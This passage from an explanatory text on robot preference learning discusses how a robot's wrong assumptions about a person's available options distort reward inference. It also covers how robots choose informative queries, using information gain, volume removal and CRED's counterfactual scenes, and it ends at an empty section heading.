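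## What if the robot is wrong about what the person could have done?

When someone demonstrates a path, the robot has to assume what else they could have done, and a wrong assumption can reverse what it learns.

Suppose the owner guides the arm by hand and cannot reach far enough to take it over the laptop, so only Routes B and C are possible. With β = 1, a careful owner then takes Route B with probability 0.73 and a hurried owner with probability 0.88. A robot that starts at even odds and knows Route A was impossible lowers its belief that the owner is careful to 45% after seeing Route B, as in the earlier comparison between Routes B and C. A robot that wrongly assumes Route A was possible raises that belief to 86%.

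Watching for longer makes the error worse. Each time a hurried owner takes Route B, the mistaken robot multiplies the odds that the owner is careful by six, so after five mornings the odds are nearly 8,000 to 1. Taking Route C would raise them even faster, so any choice this owner is able to make counts as evidence of care.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan named this mismatch in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). It can arise because a person overlooks an option or is unable to choose it. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

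### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues classify mismatches by two questions. The first is whether the robot's assumed set of options contains only some of the person's real options, contains all of them plus others, or leaves some out while adding others. The second is whether the person could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined, judged by their true reward. This gives five kinds of mismatch rather than six, because in the first case every option in the assumed set is also open to the person, so the best one must be too. The classification leaves out cases where the person does something outside the assumed set, because the robot would notice a choice it had thought impossible and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

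The coffee routes can illustrate all five. In every row below, the owner takes Route B, the best route available to them, and the robot starts at even odds with β = 1. The last two columns give the probability that the owner is careful.

| Kind of mismatch | Owner | Routes open to the owner | Routes the robot assumes | With the real set | With the assumed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, best option open | Careful | A, B, C | A, B | 86% | 89% |
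| Larger set, best option open | Careful | A, B | A, B, C | 89% | 86% |
| Overlapping sets, best option open | Careful | B, C | A, B | 45% | 89% |
| Larger set, best option closed | Hurried | B, C | A, B, C | 45% | 86% |
| Overlapping sets, best option closed | Hurried | B, C | A, B | 45% | 89% |

In the third row, the robot correctly infers that the owner is careful, but only by luck. It assumes the owner preferred Route B to a route the owner could not take. The same reasoning misleads it about the hurried owners in the last two rows.

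### What the mistakes cost

To measure the effect of such errors, Freedman and colleagues simulated four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, each with a goal in one corner and patches of lava. The robot was given the reward for reaching the goal but had to infer how much the person minded lava and each extra step. For each world, the researchers collected every path that would be best under at least one candidate reward function. From these paths, they drew random pairs of real and assumed choice sets, 24 pairs for each kind of mismatch. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in the real set, and the robot interpreted it using the Boltzmann rule and the assumed set.

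Regret here is the reward the robot loses by acting on its mistaken belief instead of the belief it would have formed if it had known the real choice set. It is negative when the mistake happens to bring the robot closer to the truth.

| Kind of mismatch | Mean regret | Robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, best option open | 0.04 | Usually too high |
| Larger set, best option open | −0.04 | Usually too low |
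| Overlapping sets, best option open | −0.001 | Usually too high |
| Larger set, best option closed | 0.23 | Usually too low |
| Overlapping sets, best option closed | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of mismatch, so a wrong choice set often left the robot's plan as good as before. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The largest was 24.7, which alone accounts for about half of the mean. With a larger set and the best option closed, the largest regret was 1.6. Another 24 random pairs could give quite a different mean, but the experiment shows that the mismatch in the last row can make the robot's plan much worse.

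In the disasters, the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the person has only two paths, both long and both through lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. In one version, the robot's assumed set contains both of these paths and some shorter ones. The robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but wrongly infers that they enjoy long journeys, because they passed up shorter paths with the same amount of lava. In the other version, the assumed set leaves out the path the person rejected. The path they chose is now both the longest in the set and the one with the most lava, so the robot infers that the person wants as much of each as possible.

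A complete reversal can happen only if the person chose the worst option in the assumed set. If the person had more than one option and the assumed set contains all of them, this can't happen, because the set also contains the options they rejected. It also can't happen if the best option in the assumed set was available to the person, because they would have taken it. The last row of the table for the coffee example meets the condition because the assumed set contains Routes A and B, and the hurried owner chose B despite liking it less than A.

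The mean regrets in the first two rows are equal and opposite, so they cancel out when the two kinds of mismatch are combined. Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this. Let R(C, c) be the true reward the robot earns after interpreting choice c with choice set C. If the real set is X and the robot assumes Y, its regret is

R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

If the real set is Y and the robot assumes X, its regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), which is the regret from the reverse case with the opposite sign. The average regret is therefore 0 when the two cases are equally likely and the person makes the same choice in both. A person makes the same choice in both when the best option is in both sets. The first two rows of the coffee table are such a pair, so their percentages are swapped.

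The theorem is less reassuring about real robots. Any single mistake can still be serious, and the theorem holds only if mistakes in both directions are equally common. It doesn't apply to a robot that always assumes people can do anything, because all of that robot's mistakes are in one direction.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that people might plausibly have. Most people think of a goal as the end of a journey, so the simulated person considered only paths that finished at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and its assumed set included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person, who had not considered that path, demonstrated a long one through lava. That single extra path in the assumed set was enough to make the robot's belief badly wrong and less certain than it should have been, with a regret of 0.67, though this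 was only one example in one grid world.

### People who cannot show what they want

Assistive robots face this problem constantly, because their users often have physical limitations and have to steer a many-jointed arm with a simple joystick. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a hypothetical user who wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but whose best demonstration spills three-quarters of the coffee.

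Suppose a user spills three quarters of a cup of coffee, and the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that they gain a point for each quarter that stays in the cup or for each quarter that spills. If it assumes the user could have spilled any number of quarters from none to four, then with β = 1 it becomes 88% sure that they wanted a spill, because someone who wanted to keep the coffee would probably have spilled less. If it knows that the only alternative was to spill everything, it becomes 73% sure that they wanted to keep the coffee.

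A robot will rarely know a user's limits exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it should overestimate or underestimate them. Their proofs assume the person always picks their best available option, which is the limit of very large β. Each choice is then either fully consistent with a reward function or rules it out.

Adding an option to the set the robot assumes the person had can only rule out more reward functions, because the person's choice must then be at least as good as one more alternative. A robot therefore tends to be too confident when it overestimates what the person could have done, and too cautious when it underestimates it. In the worst case, overestimating makes the robot certain of the wrong reward. For example, if a hurried owner takes Route B and the robot wrongly believes Route A was open, it will assign a probability of 0 to the owner being in a hurry, and no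 later evidence can raise it. In the worst case of underestimating, the robot assumes the person could only have done what they did. Every reward function is consistent with a choice from one option, so the robot's belief doesn't change.

With a finite β, underestimating a person's options can slightly mislead the robot. Suppose a careful owner could have taken any route, but the robot thinks Route A was unavailable. Seeing the owner choose Route B once lowers its belief that they are careful from 50% to 45%. This error fades with more data because, under the Boltzmann rule, the odds between Routes B and C are the same whether or not Route A is available. On mornings when they don't take Route A, a careful owner takes Route C 27% of the time and a hurried owner takes it 12% of the time, so the robot can eventually tell them apart. The error from overestimating a person's options grows with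 more data, as the hurried owner's five mornings showed.

### Generating the alternatives

The robot might simply wait for people to reveal their limits, and treat the demonstrations it has seen as the whole choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey show why this takes too long. People who are trying to teach a robot show it their best attempts and not their worst. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the person has n options, the probability that they show their worst option at least once in N demonstrations is at most

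1 − [(n − 2 + exp(β)) / (n − 1 + exp(β))]ᴺ

If a user can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, then with β = 5 the chance that they turn it over in any one demonstration is at most 1 in 149. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen them do so is at most 29%.

Their algorithm therefore generates the missing alternatives itself. It assumes that a person who gave a certain demonstration could also have given a similar or simpler one, and it produces three kinds:

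- **Noisy versions** bend the demonstrated path slightly at random, as if the user's hand had slipped.
- **Sparse versions** stay as close as possible to the demonstration while using fewer or smaller joystick commands, as if the user had paid less attention.
- **Steady versions** also stay close to it but change the joystick command as little as possible from one moment to the next.

For the sparse versions, the algorithm looks for the joystick commands U that minimise

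‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

Here ξ is the demonstration, g(U) is the path those commands would produce, ‖U‖₁ is the total size of the commands, and λ weights simplicity against similarity. For the steady versions, the second term sums the squared changes between successive commands. The robot adds all these alternatives and the demonstrations to its choice set and updates its belief as usual. If the simpler versions spill more coffee than the user did, the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright. It can then plan a path that spills nothing, even though the user never demonstrated one.

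Jonnavittula and Losey simulated people with different handicaps. One could see only nearby lava, two could react only every so often while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and one had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. In these tasks, a robot using the algorithm worked out from the simulated people's poor demonstrations what they wanted. A robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything was more confident than one that knew the real choice set, and robots that underestimated people were less confident, as the theory predicts.

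They then asked ten students to teach a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. Each task was designed to make good teaching difficult. Participants had to steer around a barrier without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the arm moved with added noise, and carry coffee with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved across the table. They gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The algorithm estimated the intended reward weights more accurately than the robot that assumed people could do anything, and the behaviour it planned was closer to what participants were trying to show. It also did better than a robot that considered only noisy versions, so including the simpler alternatives helped. Participants rated it significantly higher than both (p < 0.01).

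The study is good evidence that people's failures can mislead a robot and that the robot can partly correct for them. It is weaker evidence about users with disabilities, because the participants were students with an average age of 22 and the researchers had designed the limitations. The settings that control how alternatives are generated also need tuning, possibly for each environment.

Building the choice set around the demonstration can lead the robot to mistake an accident for a preference. If an owner fumbles the joystick and swings the cup wide, the simpler versions in the set may all lack the swing, and the robot may infer that the owner wanted it. The argument that errors from a small set fade with more data does not apply here, because it depends on the robot fixing the set before it sees the demonstration.

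### Should the assumed set be large or small?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options the person could have chosen, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming a small one. Robots that assumed too large a set were usually underconfident in Freedman and colleagues' grid worlds, but they are overconfident in Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs.

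Part of the disagreement about confidence comes from β. If people never err, an extra option can only rule out reward functions. With a finite β, it can make the robot more or less confident. After the owner takes Route B, adding Route A to an assumed set of B and C raises the robot's belief that the owner is careful from 45% to 86%, but adding Route C to an assumed set of A and B lowers it from 89% to 86%. Route C weakens the evidence because mainly careful owners might choose it over Route B. If owners never erred, the robot would be certain that the owner was careful with or without Route C. Freedman and colleagues' robots used a finite β, so their results don't contradict the proofs.

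This doesn't settle everything, because Jonnavittula and Losey dropped the assumption of perfect choice in their simulations and still found that overestimating people made robots overconfident. Their simulated users had limits that ruled out good options in particular, whereas the sets of options in the grid worlds were random. But robots in the grid worlds were usually underconfident even when the assumed set was too large and the best option was unavailable, which is close to a limited user's situation. Nobody seems to have run both methods on the same tasks to find out why.

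The advice conflicts less than it seems to. If the person could have chosen every option in the robot's set, their choice is the best option in both the robot's set and their own. This is the first kind of mismatch in the table, where the mean regret was 0.04. A robot that overestimates what a limited person can do is in the fourth row, where the mean regret was 0.23. Freedman and colleagues' own results therefore favour a small set for limited people, as long as it contains nothing they couldn't do. Their case for a large set is that it avoids the overlapping sets in the last row. A robot ends up in that row if it tries to keep its set small but wrongly keeps Route A and drops Route C.

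A small set of options can also lead the robot to infer a preference the person doesn't have. Someone with perfect control of the joystick might tilt a jug because they want it to pour. If the robot compares this only with clumsier motions that tilt the jug further, it will infer that they wanted the jug upright. The robot cannot tell from the motion alone whether the person meant to tilt the jug or could not avoid it.

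Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) notes that economists most often assume, sometimes without saying so, that everyone chooses from all the feasible options or from some known subset of them. It also notes that a choice from a set of one reveals nothing about preferences, which is Jonnavittula and Losey's worst case for underestimating a person's options. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for data that do not settle every question, researchers must either restrict how preferences and choice sets can vary or collect richer data. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) asks whether researchers need to separate preferences from choice sets if they only want to know how a change would affect people's welfare. A robot planning a new route for its owner usually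 does need to separate them, because an owner who dislikes Route A would want something different from the robot than an owner who never thought of that route.

### Inferring what the person noticed or could do

A robot can treat the choice set as another unknown instead of assuming it knows the set. Suppose it starts by assuming that the owner is equally likely to be careful or hurried, and that either type is equally likely to have noticed Route A or missed it. After the owner takes Route B, the probability that they are careful is 59%, between the 45% and 86% found under the two fixed assumptions. The probability that they had noticed Route A falls from 50% to 34%, because a hurried owner who knew about it would probably have taken it.

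The robot could then point out Route A and watch which route the owner takes the next morning. The probability that the owner is careful rises to 90% if they take Route B again and falls to about 6% if they switch to Route A. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person, though they did not test this.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that infers both the person's reward and what they noticed. The test mazes had a pink goal and a yellow goal, and some blocks had gaps that people could walk through but might overlook. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred the pink goal but had not noticed the gaps. Blocks enclosed the pink goal in two of the three mazes, so the walker went to the yellow one in both. A model that inferred only the reward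 assigned a high probability to the walker preferring yellow. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, because the walker had gone to the pink goal in the third maze, where they could see a way in.

Rane and colleagues showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% of them correctly inferred the walker's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the reward-only model's, but each figure is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the gaps, so the experiment shows that people can account for this possibility when told about it, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The researchers also told the joint model which features a walker might miss, but a kitchen has far more things a person could overlook.

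A simpler approach is to treat lack of skill as random error. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) describes a robot that infers a person's reward weights and reliability together, with reliability serving as β. In simulations of people steering a mobile robot, the robot's regret was about 100 times larger when it assumed a fixed level of expertise than when it inferred the level. The fixed level was always deliberately wrong, for example high for a novice, so a reasonable guess would have led to less regret.

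Random error poorly describes someone who can never do a particular thing. A hurried owner who cannot take Route A chooses Route B 88% of the time and Route C 12% of the time. A careful owner with β = 2 and all three routes available chooses Routes B and C in almost exactly the same proportions, and takes Route A only 0.2% of the time. If a robot inferred β along with the reward but assumed that all three routes were open, it would conclude that the hurried owner was careful and unusually reliable.

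Other researchers infer the person's limits and assume that the robot already knows the goal. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that watches a partially disabled robot and a helper carry an object together, then takes the helper's place. The watching robot evaluates many possible limits on the disabled robot's movements by how well each would explain what both robots did. The helper's actions are evidence because the helper has to compensate for whatever its partner cannot do. With two robot arms on fixed bases, using both robots' actions roughly halved the error in the inferred limits.

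The new tasks had obstacles that called for different movements. The robot succeeded in 92.6% of trials when carrying a rod in two dimensions, 85.2% with fixed arms and 63.0% with arms on moving bases. A robot told its partner's true limits succeeded in 96.3%, 88.9% and 70.4%, and one that ignored them in 51.9%, 0% and 25.9%. Knowing what a partner can do clearly helped a lot in these tasks, but Ye and colleagues supplied the goals and an accurate model of how the robots chose their actions, and a robot working with a person at home would have neither.

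Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) do the same for attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They simulated drivers who planned as if some objects on the road did not exist, and inferred from the driving which objects each driver tended to ignore. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary model, which assumed that the driver saw everything, to a driver who tended to ignore ice. Even with an added reward for driving on ice, the model could not reproduce the behaviour. The driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the model mostly avoided one of them. It also drove more erratically and sometimes missed the destination. A robot could treat a poor fit like this as a sign that its assumptions are wrong, but it would get no such sign from the hurried owner who looks like a careful one with β = 2. Banerjee and colleagues tested only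 simulated drivers and left inferring attention and rewards together to future work.

Sensors can give a robot evidence that it couldn't get from the person's movements alone. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable robot that helps people move an arm. When the arm leaves the expected path, the person may be aiming somewhere else or may lack the strength to follow the path. If the person keeps pushing against the robot, the controller changes the path. If their muscle activity doesn't match the force their arm produces, the controller revises its estimate of their strength and adjusts its help.

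Nine healthy people reached for targets at three heights, with and without weights on their wrists. The controller was not told the target height, but under every load it adjusted its planned path so that higher targets got higher paths. The average gap between the arm and the planned path was 0.017 radians, compared with 0.041 when the controller estimated both quantities without deciding which explanation fitted better, and 0.127 when it kept the original path. A controller can reduce this gap simply by moving its path towards the arm, so the correct order of the paths is better evidence that it recognised the person's aim. In a second experiment, participants moved a cup before and after tiring their arms with weights. The controller's estimates of their strength fell and its help increased, as they should, but tracking also became significantly worse.

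*GRACE* (2025) uses scores from a standard functional assessment to predict, before the task begins, which arm positions a person can reach unaided, so a caregiving robot need not infer these limits from what the person does. From a similar assessment, the coffee robot could learn that its owner cannot guide the arm over the laptop, but not whether an owner who can reach that far had ever thought of doing so.

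## How does a robot reason about preferences the person might have had?

When the owner takes Route B, the robot becomes more confident that they are careful, but only because it can predict that a hurried owner would probably have taken Route A. It can predict this without having watched such an owner because its choice model gives every option a probability under any reward function, including ones the owner does not have.

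A robot that learns by imitation cannot make such a prediction. Its cloned rule turns the positions of the arm and the laptop into a movement without representing what the owner wants, so the robot cannot change the owner's preference in the rule and see which route would follow. It could clone a second rule from someone who really is in a hurry, but it would first have to find and record that person.

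### Another preference or another setting

A choice model can also predict what the same owner would do in a different scene. The figures below, again with β = 1, show the probability that each kind of owner chooses Route A with the laptop in place and with it removed.

| | Laptop in place | Laptop removed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful owner | 4% | 67% |
| Hurried owner | 87% | 87% |

When comparing the rows, the robot keeps the scene it observed and predicts what the owner would have chosen under each candidate preference, at most one of which matches the owner's real preference. When comparing the columns, it keeps the owner's real preference and predicts what they would choose if the laptop, which is really there, were gone. This second prediction requires the same weights to apply in the new scene, and a later section discusses whether they do. Both comparisons are counterfactual, but unlike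 the generated demonstrations in the previous section, neither varies what the owner was able to do.

A robot can also combine the two. The candidate owners' probabilities of taking Route A differ by 83 percentage points with the laptop in place but by only 20 without it, so the robot would learn much less from watching the choice without the laptop. If the robot can ask questions, it should look for ones that the candidate owners would answer differently.

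Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit the people on its track unless someone diverts it. One person wants to minimise the number harmed, and another refuses to divert a train onto anybody. They disagree only when both tracks have people on them and the train's own track has more. Such cases are rare, so a system that learned only from common situations might never find out which view its user holds.

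### How much an answer is worth

Entropy measures how uncertain the robot's belief is. With logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit, and an even belief between two kinds of owner has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The information gain of a query is the average amount by which the answer lowers this entropy:

IG(Q) = H(w) − Σ P(q | Q) · H(w | q, Q)

Q is the pair of trajectories on offer, w stands for the owner's weights, and the sum covers both possible answers q.

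Suppose the robot starts out thinking the owner is equally likely to be careful or hurried, which is 1 bit of entropy, and asks the owner to choose between Routes A and B. It predicts a 54% chance that the owner will choose B, which would make it 89% sure the owner is careful and leave 0.50 bits. It predicts a 46% chance of A, which would make it 95% sure the owner is hurried and leave 0.29 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.40 bits, so the question gains about 0.60 bits on average. If the robot asks about Routes B and C instead, the probability that the owner is careful moves only to 45% or 69%, and the expected gain is about 0.03 bits. The robot would need more than 20 such answers to learn as much as one answer about A and B gives it on average.

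The same quantity can also be written as

IG(Q) = H(q | Q) − Σ P(w) · H(q | w, Q)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will get. The second is the owner's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the kinds of owner they might be. For Routes B and C, the terms are 0.71 and 0.68 bits, so most of the robot's uncertainty comes from the owner's inconsistency and very little from not knowing what kind of owner it has.

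### Questions that people can answer

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used an earlier criterion for choosing queries. The robot constructed pairs of trajectories that obeyed the physics of its task, and asked the person to compare the pair expected to rule out the largest volume of possible reward weights. In simulated driving, this method found the right reward function faster than asking unselected queries or selecting queries from trajectories that the robot had not constructed for the purpose.

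Volume here means probability. Before the robot rescales its belief to add up to 1, an answer with an overall probability of p removes a share 1 − p of it. The expected share removed is therefore the sum of p(1 − p) over the possible answers. For the coffee routes, the two criteria give these scores:

| Query | Expected share removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Owner's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
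|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or an identical A | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A or B | 0.497 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A or C | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| B or C | 0.313 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with two identical options, such as the same route shown twice, always achieves the highest possible score under volume removal. The robot learns nothing from such a query because any owner is equally likely to pick either option. The answer therefore halves the probability of every reward function, and rescaling restores the original belief. They argue that volume removal worked in practice because the optimisation usually got stuck on some other query before finding this one.

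Nearly identical options are a more common problem. If a robot thinks its owner might want it to move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal leads it to split the range in half by asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A perfect answer would rule out half the range, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart. Information gain avoids both problems by subtracting the owner's uncertainty about the answer, and takes no more computation. It also keeps a guarantee that volume removal had. A robot that picks the best next query each time from a finite set needs at most about three times as many queries as the best possible sequence to gather 95% as much information.

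Bıyık and colleagues compared the criteria on four simulated tasks. The simulated users gave about three wrong answers on average when the robot used information gain and between five and six when it used volume removal. They also ran a study with 15 people in two simulations and 12 with a real robot. Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005), and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those queries (p < 0.05). Adding "about equal" as a third answer reduced mistakes under both criteria.

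The same paper gives a rule for when to stop asking. The robot weighs the information it expects from each query against the burden of asking, such as the owner's time, and stops when no query is worthwhile. Suppose a query must provide more than 0.1 bits on average to be worthwhile. The robot first asks the owner to choose between A and C. If the owner picks C, the robot is 98% sure that they are careful, and it stops because the best remaining query would provide only 0.06 bits on average. If the owner picks A, the robot is 89% sure that they are hurried, and it asks again because the best remaining query would provide 0.33 bits.

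*Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot maximising only information gain keeps showing the user trajectories it is unsure about, even when it has nearly worked out what they want. Its belief about their preferences becomes more accurate, but the user sees no improvement in the behaviours it shows and may conclude that the robot isn't learning.

Some uncertainty also makes no difference to what the robot does. Suppose two owners both subtract one point per metre, but one subtracts 2 points for each second above the laptop and the other subtracts 20. The robot should take Route B for either owner, so asking a question to tell them apart would not improve this delivery. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) therefore choose queries that reduce the worst mistake the robot could make in its behaviour, without trying to determine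 every weight. In their simulations, this method learned faster than other methods and produced easier questions. But the two owners would want different routes if the detour were ten metres longer, so the difference may matter later.

### Planning for each possible owner

A robot can rank queries by information gain, but it first needs good candidates. Three coffee routes give only three pairs to compare, while an arm that moves continuously has infinitely many possible trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues had their simulated robots generate 500,000 queries from random actions and choose the best of them. Random motions are easy to produce, but few show a trade-off that an owner would care about.

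Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, instead generate trajectories from preferences the person might have. CRED is short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design. Its counterfactual reasoning has four steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights from the current belief.
2. Keep a smaller number that are as different from one another as possible.
3. For each of these, plan the best trajectory as if those weights were the person's.
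4. Calculate the information gain of every pair of planned trajectories, and keep the best pair.

The second step compares the directions of the weights, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change which trajectory is best. Weights of −1 and −2 on length and time above the laptop have the same direction as −2 and −4, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the robot would plan the same route for both. The careful owner's weights and the hurried owner's weights of −2 and 0 have a cosine similarity of 0.45.

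In the coffee example, the robot would plan Route B for the careful owner and Route A for the hurried one, then ask which the real owner prefers. It would never consider Route C, which is nobody's favourite, although asking about A and C would provide 0.66 bits of information and asking about A and B only 0.60. Planning for possible owners can therefore miss the most informative query. The loss here is small, and somebody might want either of the routes offered.

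### Imagining other scenes

A fixed scene limits what any query can reveal. If the laptop is nowhere near the direct path, the robot plans the same route for every owner and has nothing to ask about. CRED therefore also searches over environments. It proposes a scene, runs the four steps in it, records the information gain of the best pair and tries another. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the gain of scenes it has not tried yet. The next proposal is the scene with the highest value of

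μ(θ) + κ · σ(θ)

where θ describes the scene, μ is the predicted gain, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how adventurous the search is.

For the two owners who subtract 2 and 20 points per second above the laptop, CRED could ask about a hypothetical table where the detour is 10 metres longer than the direct path. Crossing the laptop takes 2 seconds, so the first owner would subtract 4 points and the second 40. The first would then prefer the direct path and the second the detour, so this one question can distinguish them even though they agree about the real table. Varying the environment can also distinguish preferences that no number of choices in one scene could.

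Tung and colleagues tested CRED in three simulated domains, each with ten artificial users who had different weights:

- A spacecraft had to land on a pad. Users cared about its speed and the side it approached from, and CRED could change the wind.
- An arm delivered coffee across a cluttered table. Users cared about the length of the path and which objects the cup passed over, and CRED could rearrange the objects.
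- A delivery robot crossed a street network. Users cared about distance and terrain, and CRED could change the surface of the streets.

The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the user's true rewards and the inferred ones, where 1 is perfect. CRED reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the coffee task and 0.906 for deliveries. It passed 0.95 within four queries for the lander and ten for the coffee task. Both comparison methods ended lower. One picked the most informative pair from randomly generated trajectories. The other planned a trajectory for the average of the robot's belief about the user's rewards and added random deviations to get a second, so it didn't plan for what a user with different preferences would want. This second method's accuracy levelled off at about 0.6, and it stopped producing informative queries after about eight.

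Removing either half of CRED lowered its final accuracy or slowed it down in all three domains. Choosing scenes at random also worked less well than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random scenes did at least as well as CRED. These trajectories didn't have to reach the customer, so they varied more.

An earlier test shows how much counterfactual reasoning and environment design depend on each other. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) had robots learn on one map of a grid world and then plan on others. With both, the robots fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 0.7%. The shortfall was 4.5% with counterfactual reasoning alone, 4.8% with environment design and planning for the average belief, and 4.4% with random trajectories. In a fixed scene, counterfactual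 reasoning (planning for different possible owners) had no advantage over moving at random.

In the 2026 study, 25 people also answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The table gives the median results.

| | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Planning for the average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
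| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload, lower is better | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except its accuracy in the coffee task against random trajectories and scenes. To measure accuracy, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. Those preferences depended only on features the robot already knew. The study shows that people can answer CRED's questions and that their answers are useful, but the robot's problem was easier than it would be with an owner whose reasons it had not anticipated.

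### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

CRED's robots began with a uniform belief, but a household robot may already have seen its owner carry the cup. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses demonstrations to form the initial belief, then refines it with queries. If the owner neglected a feature while demonstrating, the initial belief will be wrong about that feature, and the robot will have to use its first queries to correct the error.

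Merker and colleagues use their diagnosis of neglected features to correct the robot's belief before the first query. Suppose the owner neglected only the cup's distance from a bystander. The robot keeps what it learned about the tilt and the laptop, but treats every weight on the bystander feature as equally plausible. It also uses a language model to identify features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the distance to an apple, and pulls their weights towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the bystander, so information gain favours pairs of trajectories that differ in their distance from that person.

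The robot can also tell the owner which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. It then uses the separate β for each feature to interpret the answer:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(Σ βₗ · wₗ · φₗ(ξ))

Here φₗ is feature l of trajectory ξ, and wₗ is its weight. The robot sets βₗ to 0 for every feature it did not name, assuming the owner ignores those features completely. If the owner still considers the laptop, the robot will wrongly attribute the whole choice to the bystander.

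Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and a similar one with a stove, covering 20 combinations of neglected features. Compared with standard information gain, correcting the belief improved the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement came after four queries in the stove task.

Explanations had mixed effects in the simulations. When the demonstrations neglected only one feature, a robot that gave explanations did well at first and then got worse. Answers about the bystander alone contain no information about how to balance the bystander against the laptop. When the robot gave explanations without first correcting its belief, it ended up performing worse than the standard method.

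The results were better with 12 real participants, who answered ten queries in each task. Correcting the belief and giving explanations each improved what the robot learned, and doing both worked best. Explanations also reduced the participants' workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not significantly prefer them. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

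The study tested the robot's questions but not its ability to identify which features the demonstrations had neglected. A simulated demonstrator produced the careless demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the list itself, and it sometimes included a feature that the demonstrations had covered well. It then discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

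### Cost and realism

Planning for many possible owners takes a lot of computation. If CRED kept ten sets of weights and tried 20 scenes, it would have to solve 200 planning problems and score 900 pairs of trajectories to ask one question. Tung and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest evaluating scenes in parallel. Keeping a belief is also harder when the reward function is a neural network with thousands of parameters instead of a few weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to sample such networks from the belief, so a robot can still choose queries by information gain.

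An imagined scene may also be one that nobody would ever encounter. The method of Reddy and colleagues, which asks people to label imagined behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral, makes the trade-off explicit. It looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

J measures how useful a label would be. It might be useful because several reward models disagree about the trajectory, for example. The probability p comes from a model of how the world behaves, and λ sets how much realism counts. If λ is 0, the user may see nonsensical behaviour that would never happen, but if λ is very high, the method stays so close to ordinary behaviour that it finds nothing interesting to ask.

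By imagining outcomes, the robot can learn about dangers without causing them. In a simulated navigation task, this method learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The methods it was compared with recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the users were simulated and could label any scene correctly. A real person may choose differently when looking at arrows drawn over a picture of somebody else's table than when the cup is above their own laptop.

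### When the robot's candidates are wrong

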